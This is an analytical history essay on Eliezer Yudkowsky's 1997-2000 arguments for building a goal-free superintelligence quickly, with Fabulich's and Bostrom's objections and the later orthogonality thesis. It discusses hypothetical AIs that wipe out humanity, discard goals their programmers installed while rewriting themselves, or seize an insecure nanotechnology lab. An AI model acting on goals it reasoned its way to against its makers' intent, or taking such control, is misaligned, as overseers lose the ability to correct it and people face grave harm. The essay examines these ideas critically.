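In 2008 Yudkowsky concluded that you can't manipulate confusion. If something fundamentally confuses you, he argued, neither relating it to other confusing things nor devising a clever plan to work around it will help. He had begun to approach the question differently by January 2002, when he told the list that to answer "What is the meaning of life?" you must first understand how evolution accidentally produced creatures who ask it and aren't content with their inbuilt goals. He added that he really had to update the FAQ.

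### A test with numbers

Suppose we can either build a superintelligence now or wait, and the world may be in one of three states. In state N, nothing matters. In state M1, value exists and any mind that discovers what is right will do it. In state M2, value exists but doesn't motivate every mind, so a superintelligence may not care about it. The probabilities and scores below are invented.

| State | Probability | Score if built | Score if not yet built | Probability × difference |
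|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: nothing matters | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M1: value binds every mind | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | +45 |
| M2: value doesn't bind every mind | 0.1 | −1000 | 10 | −101 |
| Expected utility | | −50 | 6 | −56 |

The expected utilities are:

- Build: (0.4 × 0) + (0.5 × 100) + (0.1 × −1000) = −50
- Wait: (0.4 × 0) + (0.5 × 10) + (0.1 × 10) = 6

Yudkowsky was right that the state in which nothing matters can't change which option is better, because it adds the same amount to both. If M1 were the only other possibility, building would be better by 45. When M2 is included, building is worse by 56, even though M2 is the least likely of the three states.

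In his answer about human extinction, Eliezer1997 accepts that wiping out humanity might be right, or that nothing might be right. He again leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity and be wrong to do so.

Dan Fabulich pointed out the missing state at the time. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) objected on 24 March that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" are not the only possibilities, because a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, the AI might value this result positively and he might value it negatively. Both would be correct, and he would have good reason not to support building the AI. He wrote that this possibility does not drop out of the equation. Fabulich was thinking of subjective value, but his objection works equally well if value is objective and the AI is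 indifferent to it.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he wasn't going to go over this again, because Fabulich was discussing an outdated part of his design. The AI would now simply assume that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This assumption may be enough to get an AI to make choices, but Fabulich had asked whether people should build it, and his worry was justified if the AI's choices might be correct only to the AI.

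The result depends on the numbers. If the probability of N stays at 0.4, building scores lower than waiting whenever the probability of M2 is above about 4.9%. If building scored −50 in M2, which is bad but not disastrous, it would beat waiting by 39 points. Yudkowsky might also have objected to the score of 10 for waiting, since he feared that humanity would destroy itself first. If waiting also had a chance of a disaster scored at −1000 in both M1 and M2, and the other figures stayed the same, building would score higher once that chance was above roughly 9%. A person could therefore accept M2 and still want to build. But the case for building would then depend on estimates of several dangers, and Eliezer1997 thought he had made such estimates unnecessary.

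### Utility as a substance

One mistake that Yudkowsky identifies in 2008 is his old idea of utility as a sort of stuff, which a meaningless life had none of. But the argument works just as well if both options have a utility of 100 instead of zero. The possibility that everything is equally meaningful therefore doesn't affect the choice either. In the table, giving both options 100 in state N would raise the expected utilities to −10 for building and 46 for not building, and building would still lose by 56.

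Some of his code shows how he pictured it. On 9 February 1997 Yudkowsky sent the list a deliberately simplified program in which every goal stores its value as a whole number. Survival is worth 700, reproduction 400 and embarrassment −300. The program works out the value of other goals from how much they help or hinder these. Dressing properly helps reproduction with a weight of 0.32 and has a weight of −0.74 for embarrassment:

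(0.32 × 400) + (−0.74 × −300) = 128 + 222 = 350

The program needs starting numbers, and Yudkowsky gave it three of the kind that evolution supplies. He wanted to replace such numbers with "intrinsic value", which he called the only logical basis for a goal system. He wrote that any value that varied arbitrarily with the observer was "nothing to me".

Treating utility as a substance doesn't ruin the argument by itself, because any equal scores would cancel just as well. But it probably helped him overlook M2. If value is something that outcomes contain, then Fabulich's wish not to become spare parts adds no value to the outcome, and the case where people merely care about things looks like the case where nothing matters. *Don't be objective about your subjectivity*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, discusses people who make a similar move, from "there is no objective morality"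 to "anything goes". It argues that they have made their ethics subjective but not their metaethics. They accept that values come from people, but still assume that only values from somewhere else would count.

Using zero for the case where nothing matters raises a subtler difficulty, because outcomes might then have no utilities at all rather than equal ones, and it isn't obvious how to add a missing number to a sum. I don't think this weakens Yudkowsky's argument much. A person who would have no reason to prefer any act if nothing mattered can reasonably decide by considering the cases where something does.

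### "Right" and "compelling to any mind"

The other mistake he identifies, the fatal one, was to think of "should" as an abstract essence of compellingness, whatever makes you do something, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He therefore assumed that an argument able to compel any mind at all must be what people mean by "right". If that were so, value that failed to compel a mind would be a contradiction, and M2 would have no place in the table.

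But "right" and "compelling to every mind" mean different things. A smoker may be sure that he ought to quit and still go on smoking. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar gap in himself. In the message with the code, he distinguished a goal's value, which governs what a person wants, from its justification. He reported that some of his highly justified goals had negative values for no real reason, and that he tried to make himself follow the justification instead, which his mind didn't do automatically.

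Probably no argument could compel every possible mind, either. Suppose that some argument persuades a very intelligent machine to protect people. Engineers could build a second machine that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible, and give it a complete copy of the first as an adviser. The second machine could ask the adviser what is right, get the best available answer, use it to predict how moral people would behave, and go on making paperclips. The same construction works for any argument. It shows that a mind can understand a moral argument without changing what it pursues. It doesn't show that such a machine is likely, which depends on how people build their machines. If this is correct, the probability of 0.5 for M1 was far too generous to Yudkowsky.

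Yudkowsky could have said that a being which ignores a sound moral argument isn't truly intelligent. But he would then have needed a reason to think that the machine that people were about to build would be intelligent in that sense, and not just powerful.

Because he mistakenly believed he had proved that the meaningless case could be ignored, he also saw no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously. He later thought he could have found the logical gap if he had attacked his own position as hard as he attacked other people's.

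### What a moral realist could still defend

The case against Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, is wrong. A realist can keep the central claim of Externalism, that questions of right and wrong have answers independent of human opinion. She can also hold that a superintelligence would probably be better than people at finding these answers, if it looked for them. And she can say that everyone has a reason to do what is right, even people who don't care about it, because someone can have a good reason to do something without being moved to do it.

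To infer from this that a superintelligence will be good, she needs a further claim about motivation. Yudkowsky's vocabulary is confusing here, because philosophers use "externalism" for the view that a person can judge an act to be right without being at all motivated to do it. Internalism is the opposite view, that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. Yudkowsky's Externalism combined objective morality with a very strong, unstated form of internalism, in which the judgement always overrides other motives.

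According to the essay *A modern nihilism*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1977) called the idea of an objective moral truth that commands obedience "queer". Mackie rejected objective values altogether. A moral realist can instead keep objective moral truth but deny that it commands obedience. A realist who wants to keep both can say that moral truths motivate every fully rational being, but must then allow that a very capable machine might not be fully rational.

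Yudkowsky has since defended a view on which moral claims can be true without compelling every mind. In the essay *By Which It May Be Judged*, he denies that rightness is written on a stone tablet anywhere in the universe. He argues that people judge the world by comparing it with something logical, much as they might check whether the product of the numbers of apples in two heaps is 6. With heaps of two and three apples, the product is 6, even though nobody would find a 6 by grinding up the table that holds them. A mind could get every such comparison right without caring about the result.

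## 1998 to 1999: the design with no built-in goals, and Nick Bostrom's objections

In 1998 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the machine. A person who doesn't know the meaning of life can conclude that it is worth finding out, and he thought a computer program could do this too. The program would start with no goals and reason its way to some, so nobody would have to choose them in advance.

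In *SITE* (1998), Yudkowsky announced the plan to the Extropians list on 7 September. It was part of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a 210-kilobyte document, which he described as about half complete, on how to write a *seed AI*, a program designed to rewrite itself into something more intelligent. Max More, another transhumanist, had doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky's reply grew until he decided it needed its own page. One section was titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a companion web page, summarises what he had written about goals.

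### From an empty mind to a first goal

Yudkowsky distinguished *interim goals*, which an AI follows while it is still guessing what is worth doing, from *external goals*, which a superintelligence would follow and know to be right. He didn't claim to know what the external goals would be. Pleasure was still his best guess, but in January 1999 he also told the list that the answer might be "some kind of exotic knot of energy".

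On 24 February 1999 Yudkowsky explained how an AI would get its first interim goal. In slightly simpler notation, the steps are:

1. The AI starts with a blank slate. It considers two propositions, exactly one of which is true. P is the proposition that some goal has a value other than zero, and not-P is the proposition that every goal has a value of zero.
2. The probability of P is unknown. Call it *p*, so that the probability of not-P is 1 − *p*.
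3. If not-P is true, all choices are equally good, so this possibility can't favour one choice over another.
4. If P is true, there is a goal, G, that matters. The AI doesn't know what G is or how much it is worth, but it can act as if G exists, without believing that it does.
5. The AI applies its general knowledge about goals to G. For example, it may have learned that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it. It now has something to do, which is to think about G.

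Steps 3 and 4 repeat the cancellation from his 1997 argument, and it again works for any *p* above zero. But if two options would be equally good when P is true, the AI has no reason to prefer either.

The day before, Yudkowsky had compared choice to a heat engine. An AI can choose only if one option seems more desirable than another, just as a heat engine can do work only if one part is hotter than another. He thought such differences in desirability already existed, because joy is more likely to be good than pain, and higher intelligence is more likely to lead to the best future. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI thinks there is a 2% chance that joy is good and a 1% chance that pain is, and that either would be worth 100 if good. Promoting joy then scores 2 and promoting pain scores 1, so the AI promotes joy even though it thinks joy is probably worth nothing.

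A blank slate contains no reason to put joy at 2% and pain at 1%. The programmers must supply those figures, or the knowledge from which the AI derives them. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, writing that the AI would need some knowledge before it could make choices about a particular world. He also told Bostrom that he would prefer programmers to adjust that knowledge to produce the interim goals they wanted, rather than install the goals directly. The AI's list of goals would therefore start empty, but programmers could still give it their opinions about what is good in the form of facts. This is a much weaker claim than the one he had made the day before, when he wrote that logic would produce goals "totally independent of what goals they start with".

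### Why he thought built-in goals would fail

If an AI can find its own goals, its programmers don't need to provide any. Yudkowsky also thought that providing them would be dangerous. Suppose the programmers install the goal "make humans happy". An AI that can reason about itself will notice that they did this, and may treat their decision as evidence that human happiness is worth something. It will then have a second, interim version of the goal, probably with slightly different priorities. He feared that even a trivial conflict between the two versions might drive the AI insane.

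*Singularity Analysis* makes a more general argument about AIs that rewrite themselves. If such an AI loses a goal it reached by reasoning, it can reason its way back to it. One faulty rewrite could permanently remove an arbitrary goal, because the AI would have no reasons from which to work it out again. Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, reasoned goals were certain to prevail over arbitrary ones, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. Even if there was no such level, he thought it nearly certain that they would prevail in practice. He also applied the argument to people, and accused transhumanists of wishful thinking if they expected to still enjoy chocolate as superintelligences.

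List members soon proposed exceptions to the original Prime Directive, which was never to let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the AI. Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know what another intelligence would consider arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied on 12 September 1998 that programmers should at least never break the rule deliberately, and restated it as "No damn coercions and no damn lies". Two days later Michael Lorrey suggested telling the AI to pursue its own rational long-term self-interest, which he expected would also harm others least. Yudkowsky objected that Lorrey was imposing his own moral prejudices on the machine, and said it should have no basic rules, not even to serve the truth.

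Yudkowsky proposed to protect an AI's interim goals by "explaining them in greater detail", and he was right that reasons can help. An employee told never to prop open a certain door may ignore the rule on a hot day, or fail to apply it in a new building. If he knows that the door keeps fire from spreading, he can do better in both cases, but only because he doesn't want people to burn. No amount of detail will help if the AI doesn't care about the outcomes the explanation describes.

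In August 1999 Yudkowsky gave his clearest account of why he expected the explanations to work. Xiaoguang Li, a reader of *Singularity Analysis*, had asked whether a superintelligence that valued stability might choose suicide as its goal, since almost any random action would bring it closer to destruction. Yudkowsky replied that such a superintelligence would be like a calculator that answers 4 to every sum, which is simple and stable but wrong. He thought that some goals were true as objective facts about the universe, and that any rational system would arrive at them just as it would conclude that light travels at 186,000 miles per second.

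Like his 1997 comparison of ethics with physics, this explains at most why minds might reach the same beliefs about goals, and leaves open whether they would act on those beliefs. In his message of January 1999, Yudkowsky had defined "objective morality" as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals and "motivates superintelligences". Including motivation in the definition made it easy to overlook the question of whether they would act.

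### Bostrom's case for choosing the values

Nick Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, thought the outcome depended on the values a machine began with. In February 1999 he was defending a FAQ that proposed programming posthumans, future beings far more capable than people, to follow a moral code. Billy Brown, another list member, called this mind control and said it wouldn't work for long. Bostrom replied on 23 February that it was more like bringing up a child. He argued that changing an existing person's values against his will violates his rights, but that choosing a mind's values before it exists wrongs nobody, because its makers are only deciding which mind there will be.

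He also thought that such values would last, because a being with a fundamental value doesn't want to change it. If you love humans, you won't choose to have a child who will exterminate them. The next day Bostrom said that the machine should be free to think about morality and even to change its fundamental values, since it wouldn't want to. When Brown suggested making sure that posthumans had a thorough understanding of human moral codes and respect for them, Bostrom answered that understanding is not enough and "the will must also be there". This was exactly what Yudkowsky's argument for building a superintelligence had left out. (Bostrom later developed the point into the orthogonality thesis, which Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, describes as the idea that an artificial agent's final goals and its intelligence are independent.)

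Bostrom had written that nobody tries to abolish his own survival instinct merely because evolution produced it, and Yudkowsky said that he was trying to do just that. But this doesn't show that people give up their fundamental values, because he was judging the instinct by a value he cared about more, which was doing what is right. His distrust of evolved preferences also applies to his own starting point, since evolution produced the human preference for joy over pain too.

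On 24 February Bostrom proposed that programmers give a superintelligence respect for human rights as a fundamental value, but leave it free to reconsider everything. He argued that if there is an objective morality, the machine should discover it and change its values accordingly, so Yudkowsky should have no objection. The table shows what Bostrom and Yudkowsky should each expect.

| | If reason leads every mind to the true morality | If minds keep the values they start with |
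|---|---|---|
| Start with respect for human rights | The AI follows the true morality | The AI respects human rights |
| Start with no goals | The AI follows the true morality | The AI pursues whatever its knowledge and heuristics happen to suggest |

Starting the machine with respect for human rights works as well as starting it with no goals in one case and better in the other, unless human rights conflict with what is right and the machine fails to notice. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as "a rational outcome of the debate", though he still preferred to influence the AI through its knowledge and worried about insanity. He had asked Bostrom to leave out safeguards against changing the goals, arguing that they would make no difference if Bostrom was right. Bostrom agreed, provided the machine was intelligent enough to know what it was doing, so for about a day they had a design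 both could accept.

### The search for values as a possible mistake

Bostrom criticised the derivation itself on 25 February. He summarised it fairly, then pointed out that no action follows from it unless you already have some idea what the objective values are. If you know nothing about them, searching for them could be the worst thing anyone can do.

This objection applies to step 5. Suppose there is a 1% chance that searching is a moral disaster and a 1% chance that failing to search is equally disastrous. The two possibilities cancel out, so the AI has no reason to search. Yudkowsky could have replied that finding out more is usually useful, but that assumes the search itself does no serious harm, and an AI that knew nothing about value couldn't assume this.

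Bostrom's other objection was that a rational agent maximises expected utility as measured by its present preferences. If you would rather spend your life playing the video game Duke Nukem than looking for objective values, and have considered the long-term consequences, then playing is the rational choice, though it may not be very noble. A moral realist can reject this account of rationality and insist that the player has a reason to do something better, but it is harder to see how this would help with a machine. On Bostrom's account, a machine with no preferences has no utility function, so no choice would be rational for it, including the choice to start thinking.

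Yudkowsky wrote again about seven hours later, but didn't answer either objection. He proposed setting aside objective morality, since his claims about AI would hold even if morality were subjective or "flat", with no goal better than another. He argued that an AI's choices follow from its reasoning, and that an AI that can learn will find ways to reason about choices in general, so it needs no initial goals. He thought superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems at all, and that because choices depend on knowledge, their choices would shift as they became more intelligent.

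This is hard to reconcile with the heat engine. If morality is flat and the AI is certain of it, no difference in desirability remains to drive a choice. *Singularity Analysis* gives a moderate probability to this case, in which a superintelligence that becomes certain all goals have zero value loses its interim goals and goes inactive. Yudkowsky can't also say that whether morality is flat makes no difference.

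Bostrom replied on 27 February that intelligent behaviour just is purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals. He gave the example of a shrewd military commander who has no emotions about the war but still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. The disagreement was partly about the word "goal". Yudkowsky used "goal system" to mean a separate part of the program that stores goals, and an AI might well do without one. Bostrom used "goal" to mean the outcome that the agent is trying to bring about. If Yudkowsky removed the separate part, he would still have to ask what outcome the rest of the program would bring about.

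### Two machines rewrite themselves

Early on 26 February, Yudkowsky (1999) tried to show in *Comparative AI disasters* that his design was safer. He imagined two AIs with nearly the same architecture. Bostrom's has "maximize joy" installed as an initial goal, with no justification. Yudkowsky's has an interim goal system that leads it to favour pleasure because pleasure is more likely than pain to be good. Both have precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans", which are ordinary beliefs with reasons attached in Yudkowsky's AI and absolute certainties, extra goals or special code in Bostrom's.

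At first the two machines make almost the same choices. Then each discovers that a goal is only a cache, a stored result that saves it from repeating its reasoning, and replaces its goal system with something more flexible. Yudkowsky's AI has the reasoning behind its goals, so it can translate them into the new system. Bostrom's AI finds no reasoning behind "maximize joy" and may discard it as the product of a bad cache. If it keeps running, it may build new goals from knowledge that nobody prepared for that purpose.

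This is a real danger for a machine that treats its own highest goal as possibly faulty code. But a machine whose goal is joy has a reason to check that its new design will still pursue joy, which is why Bostrom expected fundamental values to last. Yudkowsky's AI isn't safe by default either, since he admits that it would shut down if it replaced the interim system without thinking through the consequences. He also admits that either machine would ask for advice before changing its goals if its designer had done the job properly.

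He had realised only that day that an AI didn't need a goal system. Until then he had expected goal systems to last well into superintelligence, a view he now called "flat wrong". He thought this supported his method, since he had always expected his ideas about architecture to change and had designed accordingly. But it also gave reason to doubt his 85% estimate, which concerned how goals would behave in minds far beyond his own, because he had just changed his mind about whether such minds would have goal systems.

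### Which objections he met

The argument continued for another week, and Yudkowsky did better when it turned to human psychology. Bostrom told Brown on 28 February that people change their less important values based on their fundamental ones, and don't rationally change the fundamental ones. Yudkowsky replied that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion. His own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right".

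Bostrom answered that fundamental values can change without a rational decision, as they may at puberty. He also argued that the values people profess are often just official policies, since few would accept torment and death for them. Finally, he said that people who discover a conflict between two supposedly fundamental values must settle on some weighted combination, which shows that neither was fundamental by itself. These distinctions are reasonable, but they make it hard to imagine a counterexample that Bostrom would have accepted. Yudkowsky fairly asked whether "fundamental" just meant "whatever values don't change".

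Bostrom improved his case on 3 March with an imaginary robot, RatioBot, which exists on a computer screen. It has a list that assigns a number to every possible state of the screen, and a module that simulates every sequence of up to ten actions. RatioBot performs the sequence that leads to the state with the highest number. A smarter version can plan further ahead and set itself useful subgoals. The subgoals change as it learns, but the numbers on the list are its fundamental values, and better planning gives it no reason to alter them.

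Yudkowsky objected that humans aren't like RatioBot. He said they have innate desires, which don't change, and purposes, which they can override their desires to pursue. In his view a purpose is a proposition, and people drop it if they find it untrue. He may have been right about people, but he added that he wasn't describing how an AI *must* work, so his objection didn't rule out RatioBot as a possible machine. Bostrom readily agreed that the human mind isn't like RatioBot. His argument didn't depend on the resemblance, because RatioBot, like the paperclip machine, is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence always corrects values.

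They also disagreed about the instruction "do what is right", which Bostrom thought was almost as empty as "do what is the best thing to do". Yudkowsky answered that the value did affect him, because he would stop working for the Singularity if he came to think it was wrong. This shows that the instruction could guide Yudkowsky, who already had opinions about what counts as right and what might change his mind. A machine that began without any such opinions would have no basis for following it.

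Bostrom's position also had a weakness. Brown pointed out that a list of moral principles doesn't determine what a machine will decide. An AI that extended "harming humans is wrong" to all living things might blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom thought programmers could easily avoid this by giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. But they would have to install that desire correctly, which raises the same problem. Yudkowsky's warning that any programmed goals will contain mistakes has some force here, even for someone who doubts that a superintelligence would correct them.

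In practice, they differed over who might decide humanity's fate. Yudkowsky said he would not let "selfish, badly programmed" AIs of less than human intelligence wipe out humanity, because human beings might have intrinsic moral value. When Bostrom asked whether he felt the same about AIs of more than human intelligence, Yudkowsky said he did not and was content to let them make their own judgements. He would still oppose any attempt to destroy humanity, reasoning that a being intelligent enough to do it without making a mistake could succeed despite his opposition.

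Near the end Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom's values, which included health, happiness and long life for everyone, were *true*. Bostrom replied on 4 March that he didn't understand the question, but that he thought his values were morally far superior to Hitler's, if that was what Yudkowsky meant. He considered it an open question whether AIs would inevitably replace the goals people gave them, and he thought that with enough care people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate humanity.

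### The diagnosis of 2008

Nine years later Yudkowsky accepted something close to Bostrom's objection to the search for values, and went further. According to *Could Anything Be Right?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he had thought in 1999 that even "a ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind with nothing built in, would see that it ought to think about morality. He now argued that thinking means running some particular computation. Before an AI can decide to think about morality, it needs a reason to expect to learn more from one computation than from another, or from a Ouija board. It must also know how to interpret the result.

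The young Yudkowsky said that he didn't know what was right, what procedure would find out, or what procedure would find that procedure. A superintelligence could not escape this regress, because somebody has to write the first program. The essay quotes Marcello Herreshoff's remark that people run a program only when they don't know its output but do know an important fact about that output. Similarly, someone looking for lost keys doesn't know where they are but knows what keys look like. If Yudkowsky knew nothing about morality, he had no grounds for saying that a given program's output would be morality.

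He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorems of computer science, which he takes to mean that no plan is better on average than any other in a completely random universe. A commenter objected that the universe isn't completely random, and that the theorems average over all possible goals. The commenter's reading of the theorems supports the argument better, because a program that does well by one morality does badly by another. Its designer must therefore know something about which morality he wants it to find.

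The essay's solution is to admit that people already know a little about morality. They recognise some arguments as moral arguments and find some of them convincing. Even the young Yudkowsky's distrust of evolution came from moral intuitions that evolution had given him. Another commenter replied that intuitions in human DNA are as arbitrary as a stone tablet with "thou shalt murder" written on it. That is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's later metaethics, but it doesn't defend the 1999 design, because a mind that starts empty has no moral intuitions or written commands to reason from.

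The phrase "perfect emptiness" slightly exaggerates the original error. Yudkowsky's 1999 design included a knowledge base, rules of thumb and, if the programmers were sensible, the belief that joy is more likely to be good than pain. The AI would have had a reason to start thinking about morality only because people had given it one.

### Winning the argument

In *A Prodigy of Refutation*, Yudkowsky describes how winning debates misled him. He easily refuted proposals like Lorrey's rule of self-interest and Li's goal of suicide, and took this as evidence for his own ideas, although he had recognised in 1996 that refuting one view doesn't prove another. He writes that natural problems aren't matched in difficulty to a person's skill, and that a plan for AI has to work whether or not its author can out-argue its critics.

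He also held ideas he liked to a lower standard than ideas he disliked. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he says that he didn't yet know how dangerous it is to ask "Am I allowed to believe?" about a position you like and "Am I forced to believe?" about one you dislike. Bostrom's objections didn't force him to give up the design, because he could always find something else in the thread to answer.

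*A Prodigy of Refutation* advises against relying on other people to argue you out of your mistakes, though they may still find them. Bostrom explained in two paragraphs what was wrong with the search for objective values, but Yudkowsky spent his next message explaining why superintelligences wouldn't have goals.

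## 1998 to 2001: fear of nanotechnology, a fallback morality and Creating Friendly AI

By 1998 Yudkowsky had a second reason to build a superintelligence, unrelated to the meaning of life. He thought that without one, somebody would use nanotechnology to kill everyone, so his plan now had a deadline. In 2000 he changed the machine's design because of a much smaller worry, about what one of his supporters would want, but he kept the deadline.

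### The nanotechnology debate

In *Raised in Technophilia* Yudkowsky says that his trust in technology first weakened in 1997 or 1998, when he noticed his fellow technophiles saying foolish things about nanotechnology. They were debating whether attack would be easier than defence, and some of them thought that walls of diamondoid, a diamond-like material that nanomachines might build, would be unassailable. Yudkowsky replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, that attack had been ahead of defence since 1945, and that people couldn't even secure computer networks, though they could inspect every one and zero. By the end of the debate he had realized, for the first time that he remembers, that all intelligent life from Earth could die out. He had been a cautious teenager, reluctant to learn to drive, but he had acted as if the future could not be destroyed.

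Messages from January 1999 record a very similar debate. On 5 January Yudkowsky (1999), in *Major Technologies*, predicted that researchers would naively release their methods and that someone would then reduce the Earth to grey goo, a mass of tiny machines that turn whatever they touch into copies of themselves. He expected the matter to be over "one way or the other" by 2025, and no later than 2040. Billy Brown answered that the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had thought a good deal about prevention. One proposal was the active shield, a defensive system of nanomachines. Yudkowsky allowed that shields might stop malfunctioning machines, but he was sure they would lose to machines designed as weapons.

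Yudkowsky didn't expect deterrence to work either. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to see the other arming, and on neither gaining much by striking first. He thought a country could develop nanoweapons with less warning than nuclear weapons, and that they would be more destructive, better for a first strike and more rewarding to use. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to building them might attack while it still could.

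Two weeks later Yudkowsky asked how anyone would defend the Earth against a system of mirrors that focused sunlight on it at fifty times the normal strength. Billy Brown replied that people could stay inside their "diamondoid homes" while the defenders blew the mirrors up. But Brown conceded most of Yudkowsky's argument when he admitted that a determined attacker would eventually land a very large nuclear weapon, and that people would therefore have to move into space or live deep underground.

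Brown had made a better objection late in 1998. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler (a machine that builds things from molecules) would have more parts than a space shuttle, so human designers would advance in small steps and no group would ever be far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky could be right that attack beats defence and still be wrong about the danger, because his scenario requires somebody to acquire the weapons before anyone else can react. The dates Yudkowsky gave for a nanotechnological war have passed without one, and Brown's guess about the pace of progress has held up better.

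If this is the debate that Yudkowsky remembers, it took place later than he thinks, and he had already reached the conclusion he attributes to it. On 8 September 1998 he told the list that the only choice people could effectively make was between dying in a nuclear or nanotechnological war and having a Singularity. He had warned of grey goo as early as 1996. Perhaps the debate only made the danger vivid to him, and he later remembered it as the moment when he discovered the danger.

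In the 2008 essay he recalls deciding at once that he must have overlooked the danger because he was too attached to nanotechnology's benefits and flinched from the thought of extinction. This was a good diagnosis, and it applied equally well to his hopes for AI, but he didn't extend it to them. He mainly concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so he should work on it at full speed, as he had already been planning to do.

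### Why any superintelligence would do

On 1 August 1999 Yudkowsky explained how he had chosen his project. He had imagined the future without himself in it and predicted a nanotechnological war, then AI, then uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. AI was the first of these that was desirable, so he tried to make it happen sooner. He wrote that if uploading had come before AI, he would have supported uploading and treated AI as a toy.

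He had put dates on the sequence in March. Den Otter, a list member who wanted humans to become superintelligent before any machine did, quoted them in reply:

| Event | Earliest or most optimistic date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological war | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| A seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes superintelligent | 2025 | 2040 |

On the realistic dates, AI would lose the race by at least five years. Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving, and asked whether den Otter could now see why he wasn't being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept. *Is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a passage in which he added that he didn't care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a rush only because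 humanity might wipe itself out in the meantime. His argument about the meaning of life was a reason to build a superintelligence, and his separate argument about nanotechnology was a reason to build it soon.

Den Otter replied that any superintelligence other than yourself is an unacceptable threat, because you would be at its mercy. He wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself, and to wait on Mars if necessary. Yudkowsky answered that if only one person could win, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's chance of being that person was at most one in a hundred. He said he would rather face a superintelligence than "ravenous goo", because the goo would certainly eat him. He concluded that people should create an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

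This argument doesn't assume that a superintelligence will be good, which makes it much harder to dismiss than the one about the meaning of life. It does assume that haste makes no difference to how the machine turns out. Humanity's chance of a good outcome is roughly the chance that AI arrives in time multiplied by the chance that it is benevolent. With some invented figures:

- Hurry: 60% × 30% = 18%
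- Take longer, and use the time to make the AI safer: 40% × 60% = 24%
- Take longer, when nothing can make the AI safer: 40% × 30% = 12%

Hurrying is better than the third option but worse than the second. In September 1998 Yudkowsky had told den Otter that the forces inside a Singularity depended far more on external facts than on how people set it up. He had also said that anyone who tried to control the outcome would have to drive the AI insane to hide the truth from it. While he believed this, he could ignore the second option.

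### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned the argument into a programme of work. He began showing the document to a mailing list in September 1999 and posted version 1.0 on 1 January 2000. It gives nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010 or earlier if progress continued at its current rate, and AI a date of about 2020. The plan was to bring AI forward to 2010, or preferably 2005, in four stages:

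1. Write Flare, a new programming language that would make complicated programs easier to build and change.
2. Write Aicore, a basic framework for AI, and publish its source code so that volunteers could improve it, as they had improved the Linux operating system.
3. Persuade companies to adopt Aicore because it would help their programmers to find bugs and would make software cheaper. An industry would grow up around it, and the industry would do much of the research.
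4. Use the results to write a seed AI, and run it on rented supercomputers until it was intelligent enough to decide what to do next.

A new non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute, would coordinate the work. Yudkowsky thought $100,000 would be enough to begin, if $300,000 was available to keep the project going for three years. He also planned for failure. If nanotechnology came first, a few people might survive in space stations. After a nuclear war, survivors in Australia might find a record of the AI research and finish it. If governments tried to ban the project, it could move to Australia or China, or its programmers could go underground and submit their code anonymously.

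Yudkowsky advises readers of the plan to choose between actions by expected utility. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity, while another has a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of a Singularity. The example includes no probability for a Singularity that goes badly. He does consider whether minds that began as humans might be nicer than minds that began as machines, but he doubts it and says that either way the two camps shouldn't fight, because fighting would make war more likely.

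Yudkowsky's attitude to secrecy depended on whether a human or an AI would hold the power. He feared what a human would do with a nanotechnology laboratory, but was content for an AI to break into one. In January 1999 he had wanted nanotechnology researchers to work in threes and submit to truth tests, ideally with their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. He was willing to let anyone have the AI's source code. On 30 August he told the list, half joking, that with one planetary computer network, some open-source AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory on the Internet, the whole thing would be over before anyone had time to panic.

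Yudkowsky also wrote in the plan, with unusual frankness, that the deepest questions about the Singularity were engineering questions, and that putting them to a board of directors, a government or a worldwide vote probably wouldn't help. He wanted the decisions to stay with the engineers and didn't ask for this power himself. If the Institute's board interfered, the staff would be free to leave with the code. This is reasonable if the AI will find the right answer whatever anyone wants. Otherwise, the engineers will be deciding whose wishes count while believing that they are only solving a technical problem.

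### The Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the Institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Organisations file such forms after the year they cover, so this wording doesn't prove that the founders were already thinking about friendliness in July 2000.

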